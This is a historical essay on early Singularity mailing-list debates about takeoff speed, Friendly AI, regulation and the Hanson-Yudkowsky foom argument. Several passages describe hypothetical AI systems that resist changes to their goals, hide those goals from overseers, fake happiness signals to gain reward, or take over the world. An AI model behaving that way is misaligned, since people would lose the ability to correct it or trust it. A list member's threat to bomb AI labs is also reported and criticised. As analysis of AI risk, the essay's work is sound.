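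List members knew that feedback separated their idea of the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil's. When Goertzel defended Kurzweil's efforts to explain the subject to the public, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but said the Singularity would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. Yudkowsky had also asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) to continue.

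Yudkowsky found this bizarre, but it makes sense if each advance in chips is harder to achieve than the last. Keeping to the same curve would then take more and more thought, and faster minds might supply only enough to prevent a slowdown. Yudkowsky's account of the reply doesn't show whether Kurzweil had this in mind, but it does show that the two men disagreed about how quickly research gets harder, and neither offered a measurement.

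Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil thought the curves were inevitable, which left nothing for anyone to do. He wrote of the list, "We are people with a cause," and described Kurzweil as a man with an idea.

### Language first or code first?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky, who were friendly rivals, also disagreed about when an AI should begin to modify itself. Yudkowsky wrote up the theory behind his design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper for a book that Goertzel was co-editing.

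In April 2001 Goertzel posted a proposed path to the Singularity, and McCuller (2001), in *A fairly concrete path to the Singularity*, replied to two of its proposals. The first was a formal database of knowledge about algorithms, programming languages and AI, like the one the Mizar project was building for mathematics. Goertzel thought a young AI would absorb formal statements more easily than journal articles, which carry the social and psychological assumptions of their human authors. McCuller liked the approach but pointed out that Mizar's contributors had been working for 28 years and, even with 20,000 theorems, were still not finished.

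Goertzel also proposed an efficient programming language in which every statement had an exact formal meaning, so that an AI could reason about what a change to its own program would do. The language C was a poor choice because its programs handle memory addresses directly, so the AI would also need a formal model of the computer's memory. McCuller thought Goertzel should stay with Java and run it on better hardware.

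Goertzel wanted to build a fairly intelligent AI first and have it seriously modify itself afterwards. He suspected that Yudkowsky meant to use self-modification earlier, to get a fairly intelligent AI in the first place, and said that after a lot of thought he had not found a good way to do this. His suspicion was correct. Four months later, stage I of the August plan had the AI's rules of thumb improving one another before the AI understood anything. Goertzel was also optimistic, and a few days after posting his path he estimated that a staff of 15 to 30 could turn his existing engine into a real AI in one to three years (Goertzel, 2001).

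The question came up again in June 2002, in a thread originally titled "How hard a Singularity?". In *Seed AI*, Goertzel (2002) argued that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could rewrite its own code to become vastly more intelligent. The correspondent he quotes, apparently Yudkowsky though the message doesn't name him, expected the ability to rewrite code to come first. That order fits Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI. In April 2001, Yudkowsky had described intelligence as built up from code, through senses and concepts, to thoughts, with language as a separate addition.

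The correspondent argued that an AI "lives right next to source code" but is very far from human language. Code is far easier to experiment with than language, so the AI can gain experience faster. Code also doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI has never seen. And the AI can solve programming problems using its own concepts, instead of having to copy concepts made for human senses.

Goertzel replied that code is harder to reason about than everyday speech, which is why most people can't write it. He said speech requires broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking. Few English sentences nest several conditions about every man, every girl and some particular dog, but programmers write the equivalent all the time. He meant that an AI could communicate acceptably and ask sensible questions about subjects it didn't know, not that it would soon pass for human in conversation.

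They also disagreed about whether an AI could pick up human ways of thinking at all. Goertzel expected it to learn them implicitly, by working on problems with people. The correspondent asked what algorithm would do this, and predicted that if Goertzel didn't know in advance how it would work, nothing would happen. Goertzel answered that mathematics textbooks rarely explain which proof strategies suit which problems, so students work that out by reading proofs and asking questions. Programmers likewise learn much of their craft from other people's code.

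The order in which an AI learns its skills affects how fast it improves after reaching human level. Goertzel wrote that the gap between human level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if the code-first approach succeeded before his own, and his correspondent agreed. Goertzel seems to have meant a gap in time. An AI that learns code first is already redesigning itself by the time it matches people in everything else, so it passes them without slowing down. An AI that learns language and human knowledge first can be about as capable as a person while still unable to improve itself much.

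Suppose a self-rewriting AI doubles its ability every month, and "vastly superhuman" means a thousand times human ability. If the AI can already rewrite itself when it reaches human level, it will become vastly superhuman in about ten months. If it needs another five years to learn how, it will take almost six years, and people could talk to it and test it during those five years. On the code-first route, they might have little warning, because the AI could be a formidable programmer before it could hold a conversation.

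### How language models learned both

AI systems eventually learned language and code in a way that neither man had described. A large language model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations controlled by billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), developers start with random parameters and give the model one task, predicting the next word in a piece of text. The model does this trillions of times, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each attempt. The text includes computer programs as well as prose, so the model learns both through the same process.

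Goertzel was closer on the main point, because language models absorbed a great deal of human knowledge before AI could do much to redesign AI. They also learned from human examples how to prove theorems and write programs, much as he said students do. But he wrongly expected the AI to learn by solving problems with people, using a mechanism designed for learning procedures. He also thought programming would be a much harder skill, but the models that write fluent prose can also write programs.

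The correspondent predicted that nothing would happen unless people knew in advance how the learning would work, and that prediction has held up badly. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance. Researchers designed the training procedure without having to know what thought patterns it would produce.

But the correspondent was right that code is easier to experiment with, because a computer can check it by running tests, which nobody can do with an essay. Jane Street's *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models* describes a standard test called HumanEval, which gives a model the description of a function, has it write the function, and then runs the code against tests the model has not seen.

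The same advantage applies to much larger projects. Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Paul Dix on an AI that had written a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months into reliable software. The AI was translating an existing program into another programming language, so it could compare its work with the original. Dix argued that AI can build highly complex software if people give it direction and a way to verify the result.

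A language model that can write software still can't rewrite itself in the same way, because its abilities are in its parameters, and nobody can improve those by reading them and correcting mistakes, as a programmer would with source code. So Yudkowsky's stage II, in which the AI comes to understand its own program and moves into machine code, has no close counterpart in these systems. A model can help build its successor by doing the work of a programmer or researcher, but the successor still has to be trained, which takes time and hardware.

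Yudkowsky had also doubted neural networks, the technique that later worked. In *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) told Goertzel that neural networks, like evolution, were "generic" but not general. People could apply them to anything, but they usually solved only a tiny fraction of special cases, which AI projects then mistook for the whole problem. That may have been a fair description of the networks of 2002, but it doesn't fit later systems that use one kind of network for prose, proofs and programs.

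The reasoning both men accepted in 2002 implies that an AI that learns language first should take longer to pass beyond human level than Yudkowsky expected. But it gives no estimate of how long, and the transition could still be short if the AI learns the remaining skills quickly.

### Could regulation help?

On 23 May 2003 Goertzel pointed out that people's views on safety depended on how fast they expected a takeoff to happen. He wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant in a soft takeoff, but that such safeguards would not be available in a hard one, which would start from a radical insight in AI design. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

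Goertzel's point needs qualifying, because safeguards are possible in a hard takeoff if someone puts them in place beforehand. Yudkowsky's rule of August 2001 was meant to be such a safeguard, but only the people building the AI could apply it, and outsiders would have to trust them. So anyone who expected a hard takeoff had a strong reason to care who built the first AI and what those people believed.

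Three days later Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued for government regulation. He agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very quickly to very high levels, but he thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, with years or decades more before the Singularity. He expected difficult technical problems to remain even after the first signs of machine intelligence. He also thought a superintelligent machine would need a lot of experience before it could use its abilities wisely, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature.

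His forecast depended partly on what he called the grounding problem. He wrote that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and he saw no research making real progress on this. He was right that capable AI was about two decades away and would need much faster computers, but the grounding argument looks weaker now that language models have learned to answer questions about horses from text.

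Hibbard saw three possible policies. The first was to prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in *Wired* in 2000. Hibbard thought a ban was politically unlikely because people would want the wealth and leisure that AI would bring. He also thought it was technically impossible, because outlaws could still build AI unless all technological progress stopped.

The second was to leave AI unregulated, which he said was the view of the Singularity Institute and most members of SL4. He thought this would be politically impossible if the public had time to react, because films and novels had prepared people to fear AI. Once machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, he expected voters to reject unregulated AI just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power. He also thought it would be dangerous, because rich and powerful institutions would have motives to build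 unsafe AI, and even well-meaning ones might compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons.

Hibbard described regulation as the best of a set of bad alternatives, but he did not want it yet. He thought rules would be counterproductive while there were lots of experiments and nothing close to real intelligence, and that political demand for them would come only after a breakthrough.

This timing was the weak point of his case, as he partly acknowledged when he wrote that regulation would come too late if the Singularity followed a breakthrough too quickly for governments to act. His plan worked only if his forecast of a long approach was right. Similarly, Yudkowsky's emphasis on the builders made most sense if a takeoff would be too quick for anyone else to intervene. Neither man could test his forecast, though both gave reasons for theirs.

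Hibbard also answered a list of objections. To people who said officials were too stupid to understand AI designs, he replied that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He added that designers would in any case have to satisfy regulators that their work was safe, as they do with other dangerous technologies.

A more serious objection was that rules would slow down the projects that obeyed them and let an unsafe one win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would be slowed down more, because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled designers and network access. He expected major companies and government agencies to cooperate and put their resources into safe AI. He could also imagine the United States funding a project on a scale no outlaw could match, and noted that its federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion. His argument is reasonable if AI takes huge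 resources to build, but it fails if a few people can do it with one good idea, as believers in a hard takeoff often supposed.

He had less to say about countries that might not regulate AI. He called this a disturbing problem and hoped the world would be more cooperative by the Singularity, since non-democracies were gradually disappearing. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but did not show how he reached that figure.

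Hibbard wanted regulators to inspect an AI's values. He accepted that nobody could trace or predict a superintelligent machine's detailed thoughts, but argued that people could predict it would try to satisfy the values that reinforced its learning. He wanted those values to be human happiness, which the machine would recognize from faces, voices and body language. Unlike Friendliness as an abstract goal, these signals could be measured with the technology of the time or the near future. But a machine that learns to produce the signs of happiness has a reason to produce them by any available means, including ones that make nobody happy.

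Hibbard was still arguing for public oversight of AI twenty years later. His web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a May 2023 article, "AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent", which *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* turned down.

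## How did a hoped-for event become a feared one?

The change took place mainly between 2000 and 2006, largely in Yudkowsky's thinking. He had known since at least 1998 that superhuman minds might take people apart for their atoms. He first stopped believing that such minds would have good reasons for whatever they did, and later stopped believing that it would be fairly easy to give an AI good goals. He still wanted a Singularity in 2006, but he feared one that began before anybody knew how to choose an AI's goals.

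### An institute for going faster

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. The institute intended to build the seed AI itself. Two months later Eugene Leitl, a member of the Extropians list, wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat.

Yudkowsky replied in *Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000) that outsiders should leave AI builders alone. He expected one group to create one mind, which would create the Singularity. He thought the dynamics of technology had settled this and that no policy could change it. In his view, voting and laws make sense when people have to go on living together, but this was a single engineering decision, best handled by trusting the engineer who made it. He would trust the competence of any successful team that showed a basic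 concern with Friendly AI, and he thought a team could succeed with only part of what he knew about the subject.

Less than an hour later, Yudkowsky added a correction. He wrote that good intentions were not enough without competence, and that he was not very enthusiastic about relying on the competence of whoever built the first AI. He still thought any system of coercion would only make things worse.

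Hanson pointed out an inconsistency in whom Yudkowsky trusted. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had said that people can be stupid about emotional subjects, so he distrusted EarthWeb, an imagined network in which people, markets and increasingly advanced software would make decisions together. Now he trusted researchers to build what Hanson called a "big bang AI" because he thought scientists were benevolent. Hanson called this the Spock theory of whom to trust. The criticism was fair, since Yudkowsky had offered little evidence that scientists were benevolent enough for such a large decision.

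### What Leitl and Atkins disagreed about

Leitl defended his threat by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if they were wrong, everyone would. Yudkowsky answered that this reasoning would let anyone murder people working on a technology they distrusted, and that by the same rule he could kill Leitl for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology. Leitl said he was keeping an open mind about unpopular solutions. He also wanted people to settle beyond Earth as soon as possible, though he admitted this would protect them from runaway nanotechnology and engineered diseases but not from a superintelligence.

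Finney thought Leitl was far too sure of himself. He wrote that trying to evolve a self-improving AI would end in disaster only if the method produced an AI at all, the AI got past every bottleneck, it wanted to wipe out humanity, and it succeeded. He doubted the second step most, because a smarter brain would also be more complicated and might find it harder to see how to improve itself. Even odds on each of the four steps would give about a 6 per cent chance of disaster, which is far from certain but would still justify a good deal of caution.

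Finney also asked whether the outcome would be bad. He wasn't recommending it, but he thought replacing humanity with a far more aware and curious intelligence "may not be entirely evil". In 2000 this was still considered a reasonable point to make on the list.

Leitl's exchange with Brian Atkins, by then a director of the Singularity Institute, was much milder. Atkins told him that the institute should be the least of his worries, because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Leitl agreed that the institute wasn't a considerable threat, partly because it had so few resources. He was more afraid of military research and of people who might release evolving programs onto the internet. But he warned that evolution might enter "via the back door" once code was rewriting code, and asked whether the institute would keep its AI offline.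 He wanted its developers to keep checking that they would end up with the AI they meant to build.

List members disagreed about whether anyone could control the technology. James Rogers called most plans for releasing an AI grossly negligent and wanted builders to limit an AI's computing resources until they had contingency plans ready. Atkins replied that there would probably be no "Turing Police" within 20 years to contain all the AIs that hackers and scientists would dream up. Finney expected slow, visible progress that would give the public time to decide what it wanted. Atkins doubted that a government would outlaw a kind of software that had become a huge market, or that it could watch every line of code.

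Leitl did not want regulation yet either. He thought existing AI was harmless and that hardware would keep it below human level for some time. Although he had talked of bombing laboratories, he didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades, and he hoped professionals would write their own rules in the meantime. He told Yudkowsky in a message that he wanted to copy human minds into computers before anyone built a superhuman AI, because he thought the copies would start more slowly and be less dangerous.

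Near the end of the thread, Leitl argued that the danger depended on how fast AIs grew. If they grew slowly, it would make sense for them to return people's kindness, but if they grew fast, people were "just reabsorbable scaffold". He recommended caution until someone knew how fast the growth would be, and Hanson found this hard to argue against.

### Ten million lives

In May 2001, Yudkowsky was still counting the lives that would be lost to delay. Members of the Extropians list were discussing whether an AI might use computers all over the internet to become superhuman. Yudkowsky thought software was the main constraint, so the extra hardware would bring a takeoff forward by only a few months. He considered even that worthwhile, because "a few months could easily be ten million lives at the current death rate."

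At his earlier figure of 150,000 deaths a day, ten million people die in about 67 days. If a superintelligence would end death, as this calculation assumes, a week's delay means about a million more deaths. But the same reasoning can justify delay. With six billion people alive, a week spent on safety would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 5,700. So haste makes sense only if the builders are already almost certain to succeed, or if more work on safety would hardly help.

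Less than three weeks later, on 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, which treated a fast takeoff as a constraint on design. Because AIs might pass the human level very quickly and by an enormous distance, he ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He thought such measures might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly" in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. (In role-plays in 2002, he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it.) Two months after publication, he told the SL4 list that the deadline for finishing Friendliness was the start of a hard takeoff.

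The book gave hope and fear equal weight. It described both the benefits of success and the harm of failure as "arbitrarily large", depending on how powerful the AI became. Yudkowsky described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI as one that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. In 1998 he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to find the right goals by itself. He still hoped for a mind with better moral judgement than its makers, but he now thought they would have to design it that way.

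Yudkowsky was also fairly relaxed about an objection that later became central. In October 2000 he had reported an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An AI told to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky considered this elementary and dismissed Minsky "unless something new pops up". *Creating Friendly AI* has a similar case, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears the story recognizes the result as unfriendly, so people must have some mental machinery for judging such cases. He argued that an AI that fully understood that machinery might need no compromises in its design. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the AI would also have to act on what it understood.

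### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his earlier errors, in which he refers to his younger selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the change to roughly 2000 to 2003.

According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky did not at first admit that his old strategy was mistaken. He added Friendly AI to it as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless and a superintelligence found no true morality to follow. That let him retreat gradually, admitting a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without giving up the whole idea at once. He also wrote that his original reasons for studying how to give an AI a morality hardly mattered, because he was at last thinking about it technically and full time, which eventually changed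 his mind.

The last part of the change was in how much room for error Yudkowsky thought there was. In September 2000 he had argued that the world should trust whichever engineers got there first because there was no better option. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described realizing that even the best available course of action could get him killed. He could now accept that a plan was the best option and still expect it to fail.

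The messages of the time mostly support this account. The talk of lost lives in May 2001 and the design book in June fit the idea that he had added safety to his old strategy without giving it up. His February 2002 guess that Friendliness would take about a tenth of the work on a seed AI suggests that his change of mind was not yet complete.

But Yudkowsky seems to have been more worried in practice than his theory required. *Creating Friendly AI* doesn't read like a contingency plan. In its second chapter he described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity", and he had been urging Goertzel to design for a very rapid takeoff since October 2000. The archives also show how much others had already told him by then, including Minsky's example and Leitl's warning that the AI might not turn out as its builders intended.

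The clearest evidence that Yudkowsky had changed his mind comes from June 2006, two years before the essays. When Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely had not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result in probability theory. He said some of its criticisms of other methods still held, because it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right. By then the Singularity Institute, which had moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, had also turned its attention to finding and managing the risks of AI.

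### Which parts of the argument depend on speed?

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" before it appeared in an Oxford University Press book in 2008. Its best-known line is "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

**Goals do not follow from intelligence.** Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. An AI whose only goal is more paperclips might collect them, then earn money to buy them, then manufacture them. It would also make itself more intelligent so that it could make more paperclips, and it might kill people simply by using up the resources they need to live.

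This step contradicts Yudkowsky's earlier faith in moral truth, because a mind could know what is right and not care. But the example shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. To conclude that it probably would, one must also show that few possible goals are good for people and that the builders' methods won't reliably pick one of those few. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on the subject, goes further than the example in its entry on the paperclip maximizer, which calls an AI that nobody specifically programmed to be benevolent almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. How true that is depends on how people build the AI, since developers don't choose its goals at random.

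**A self-improving system tends to keep its goals.** If the paperclip maximizer considered rewriting itself to want staples instead, it would judge the plan by its current goals, predict fewer paperclips, and reject the change. It would resist anyone else's attempt to change its goals for the same reason. Minsky's AI, which kills people to prevent interference, is an extreme case.

The argument applies only to an AI that can predict how a change to its design will affect its goals. A less capable one might alter its goals by accident, as Leitl feared when he wrote about code rewriting code. That possibility is not very reassuring, because an AI whose goals drift could lose good ones as easily as bad ones. It also means a builder has to get the goals right and keep them right through every round of improvement.

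**A fast takeoff leaves no time to correct a mistake.** Suppose developers take three months to notice that an AI has the wrong goals and decide what to do. If its ability doubles every year, it will be about 19 per cent more capable by then. If it doubles every week, the AI will be about 8,000 times as capable, and they will have lost whatever control they had.

Of the three steps, only this one depends on the speed of the takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has to believe that the builders must get the AI's goals right on the first attempt. A slow takeoff gives people time to find and fix mistakes, and Leitl thought it would also give an AI reasons to cooperate, since it would need people for longer. But someone who expects a slow takeoff can still be worried, because time helps only if people notice the problem, and an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to hide them.

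### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about whether training could give an AI the right goals. In a 2001 paper, Hibbard had proposed an AI that values human happiness, with built-in detectors for signs of happiness, and he later defended the idea on SL4. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky used it as an example of how a goal can go wrong, warning that a superintelligence rewarded for smiles might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

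Hibbard thought the example inconsistent because it assumed an AI clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. He also objected that Yudkowsky was attacking a particular algorithm, whereas his own proposal was reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards that many algorithms can fit. He wrote that evolution and the scientific method were both examples of it. If Yudkowsky thought the whole framework must fail, Hibbard argued, he should show that in general.

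Yudkowsky replied with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. The network could tell all the pictures apart, but it used a different rule from the one its makers had in mind, and the photographs fit both rules. A network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs.

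He then gave a more exact version, in which an AI learns from three human smiles labelled as good and twelve other things, mostly dogs, cats and boats, labelled as bad. It becomes superintelligent and meets 18 new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories. Its makers want it to count only the two human smiles as good, but a rule that also counts the three smiley faces fits the original examples just as well. There are 262,144 ways to sort 18 things into two groups, and the original labels are logically compatible with all of them. The AI's choice depends on something it had before it saw the new things, such as a preference for certain kinds of rule, and more intelligence won't give it the preference its makers wanted.

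Yudkowsky said the same line of thought led to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The makers might have labelled the first fifteen examples differently if they had understood them better.

Hibbard's stronger reply, beyond the charge of inconsistency, was that people agree very widely about what counts as a human and depend on that agreement whenever they talk to each other. An AI rewarded for matching human judgements would learn to match them too, at least where people agree. In 2004 he had replaced the built-in detectors of his 2001 proposal with a two-layer system, in which the AI learns what happiness is from human agreement, and happiness then serves as the reward for its behaviour. He no longer defended the 2001 version, and asked Yudkowsky to criticize the newer one.

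Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, because an AI rewarded for human agreement might build tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard also offered refinements, such as averaging people's happiness so that the AI had no reason to simply create more people, and giving more weight to unhappiness so that it focused on the worst off. Yudkowsky compared these to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*, but he promised a footnote saying that Hibbard's proposal had changed, and a link to his reply.

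Hibbard was right that a very capable AI would know what people mean by a smile. Language models can easily explain the difference between a smiling person and a smiley face. He was also right that an AI could learn human categories from human judgements, without anyone defining them in code.

But Yudkowsky was right that an AI could know what people mean without having it as a goal. This is clearest in the 2001 design, where the built-in detectors are separate from the rest of the mind and could stay the same while the AI became vastly more intelligent. It might then know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still make trillions of them because they set off the detectors. The 2004 design is harder to dismiss, since its idea of happiness keeps improving, but it still rewards signs of agreement that a clever system might fake.

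Yudkowsky's example shows that an AI could learn the wrong rule, but gives no estimate of how often that would happen. The AI's makers could also prevent this particular mistake by adding a few smiley faces to the original examples and labelling them as bad. But they would have to think of it first, along with every other strange thing a superintelligence might find or make. Neither man discussed speed in this exchange, but it affects whether people could correct such mistakes. In a slow takeoff, they could see the AI's first mistakes and correct them with new examples, as Hibbard's plan for continued learning requires. In a fast one, the AI might already be too powerful for anyone to correct when it first encountered a molecular smiley face.

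## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one small AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. But Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10 per cent.

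They argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared at the time. Thousands of people followed the exchange, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

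Yudkowsky claimed that AI takeoff would be fast and would happen in one place. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but he doubted that it would be concentrated in this way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that scores the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definitions. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, not years or decades, and "foom" to mean an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

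### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson argued from economic history, in which he saw long stretches of steady growth, each ending when a faster mode appeared with little warning. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. By his figures, the hunters' economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farmers' every 900 and the industrial economy every 15.

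Hanson thought another change in the economy's growth rate might already be due, and would be substantially overdue within a century. The change would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. Even at one doubling a month, it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls Hanson's AI revolution "a gradual affair". That fits his view that many people would improve many technologies, but the economy he predicted would still change faster than any in history.

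Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its cause changes. He had made the same point against Kurzweil, arguing that minds much faster than human engineers should speed up Moore's law, whatever the past curve looked like. He claimed only this loose conclusion and offered no doubling time. He also admitted that he had never thought of checking his theory against past growth rates until Hanson suggested it at a conference in Oxford.

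Hanson answered that he was relying on ideas that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, while hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky had used the ideas Yudkowsky had worked out. But four events are a small sample, and Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. World growth rates also don't show how evenly people shared the gains, so Hanson needed other evidence for his main point.

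### The firm that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He said that tools often improve one another, but that the process usually runs out quickly, and that no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

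Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the tools people think with. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart knew what the tools would look like long before others did, and he had a skilled team working on tools for making tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the project would have survived even if Engelbart had seen modern software, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

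Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the system, the human brain, unchanged. If Engelbart expected better software to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a firm creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent.

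This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also makes local takeoff demanding, because the AI has to take over most of the work that drives its own improvement, including work that outside engineers and suppliers now do. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that a concentrated foom has to "swallow as much as possible" of the processes driving it. By his arithmetic, a project that created 90 per cent of the progress it used would turn the same 50 per cent gain into 45 per cent. He and Hanson disagreed about whether any AI project could reach that point before its rivals did, and in 2008 neither had a way to measure it.

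### Would a leader keep its lead?

Hanson wrote that one competitor tends to pull far ahead of the others if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. Leads tend to be smaller if firms need supplies from each other, share standards, or learn about each other's work. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson thought their leads were smaller mainly because information leaked more easily between human groups.

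Hanson thought the first machine intelligence would most likely be a computer copy of a scanned human brain. He expected many groups to try making one once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would then attract enormous investment. He couldn't imagine many different ways of copying a brain, so he thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Competition and the vast potential revenue would push firms to sell their copies early. He thought one country might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that nobody would take over the world.

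Shulman disputed the assumption that the leader would sell. A project could scan a few skilled and loyal people and run millions of copies of them, all with the same aims, to improve the technology in secret. He thought selling early would give up a monopoly, and that any government that understood the stakes would nationalize the firm first. Hanson doubted that copies would stay loyal to one another, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also argued that a firm loses revenue whenever it keeps a product to itself. Miller added that investors would lend a slower rival all the money it needed if it could expect long-term profits.

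Those points are sound for ordinary markets, but a year's lead matters much more if the leader can use it to speed up its own progress before anyone copies its technology. Hanson's answer depends on the fast growth starting only after the technology has spread. Shulman's depends on a government or firm keeping a valuable secret, and he noted that some companies and militaries had kept such secrets for months or years.

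Hanson also suspected that part of the takeover story's appeal was psychological. He cited research finding that people think about distant events more abstractly and with more confidence. He thought this made them prone to imagine the future as a global conflict with a united, alien enemy, and to overlook the possibility of trillions of quirky creatures mostly getting along. Yudkowsky pointed out that a bias towards one picture doesn't make the opposite picture true. Hanson had already said much the same, though he thought the bias should make people hesitate.

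### Evolution and brains as optimizers

Yudkowsky based his case on what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car will almost certainly not produce a vehicle, but a designer can produce one reliably. Natural selection and human intelligence both optimize in this sense, though natural selection is far weaker. He wrote that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

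Human culture is also cumulative. What a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies, but people pass on what they know through language and writing, so each generation can build on the work of the one before.

Yudkowsky considered evolution and culture to be "weak self-improvement", a term he had used on SL4, because the process making the improvements stayed almost the same. He thought exceptions such as sex, which changed natural selection by recombining genes, were rare and important enough to mark new epochs. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such fixed process, so he expected its progress to look quite different from anything in the historical record.

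Hanson argued that if changes to the optimizer matter most, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and less with cells, sex, writing and science. But of the five main events he listed from the early fossil record, perhaps two were among these changes. More recently, humans, farming and industry had each raised growth by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

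Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of optimization. For example, if the supply of prey is fixed, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but uses 10 per cent more energy can replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He also said he had never claimed that only changes to the optimizer were important, since some ordinary inventions make many others possible.

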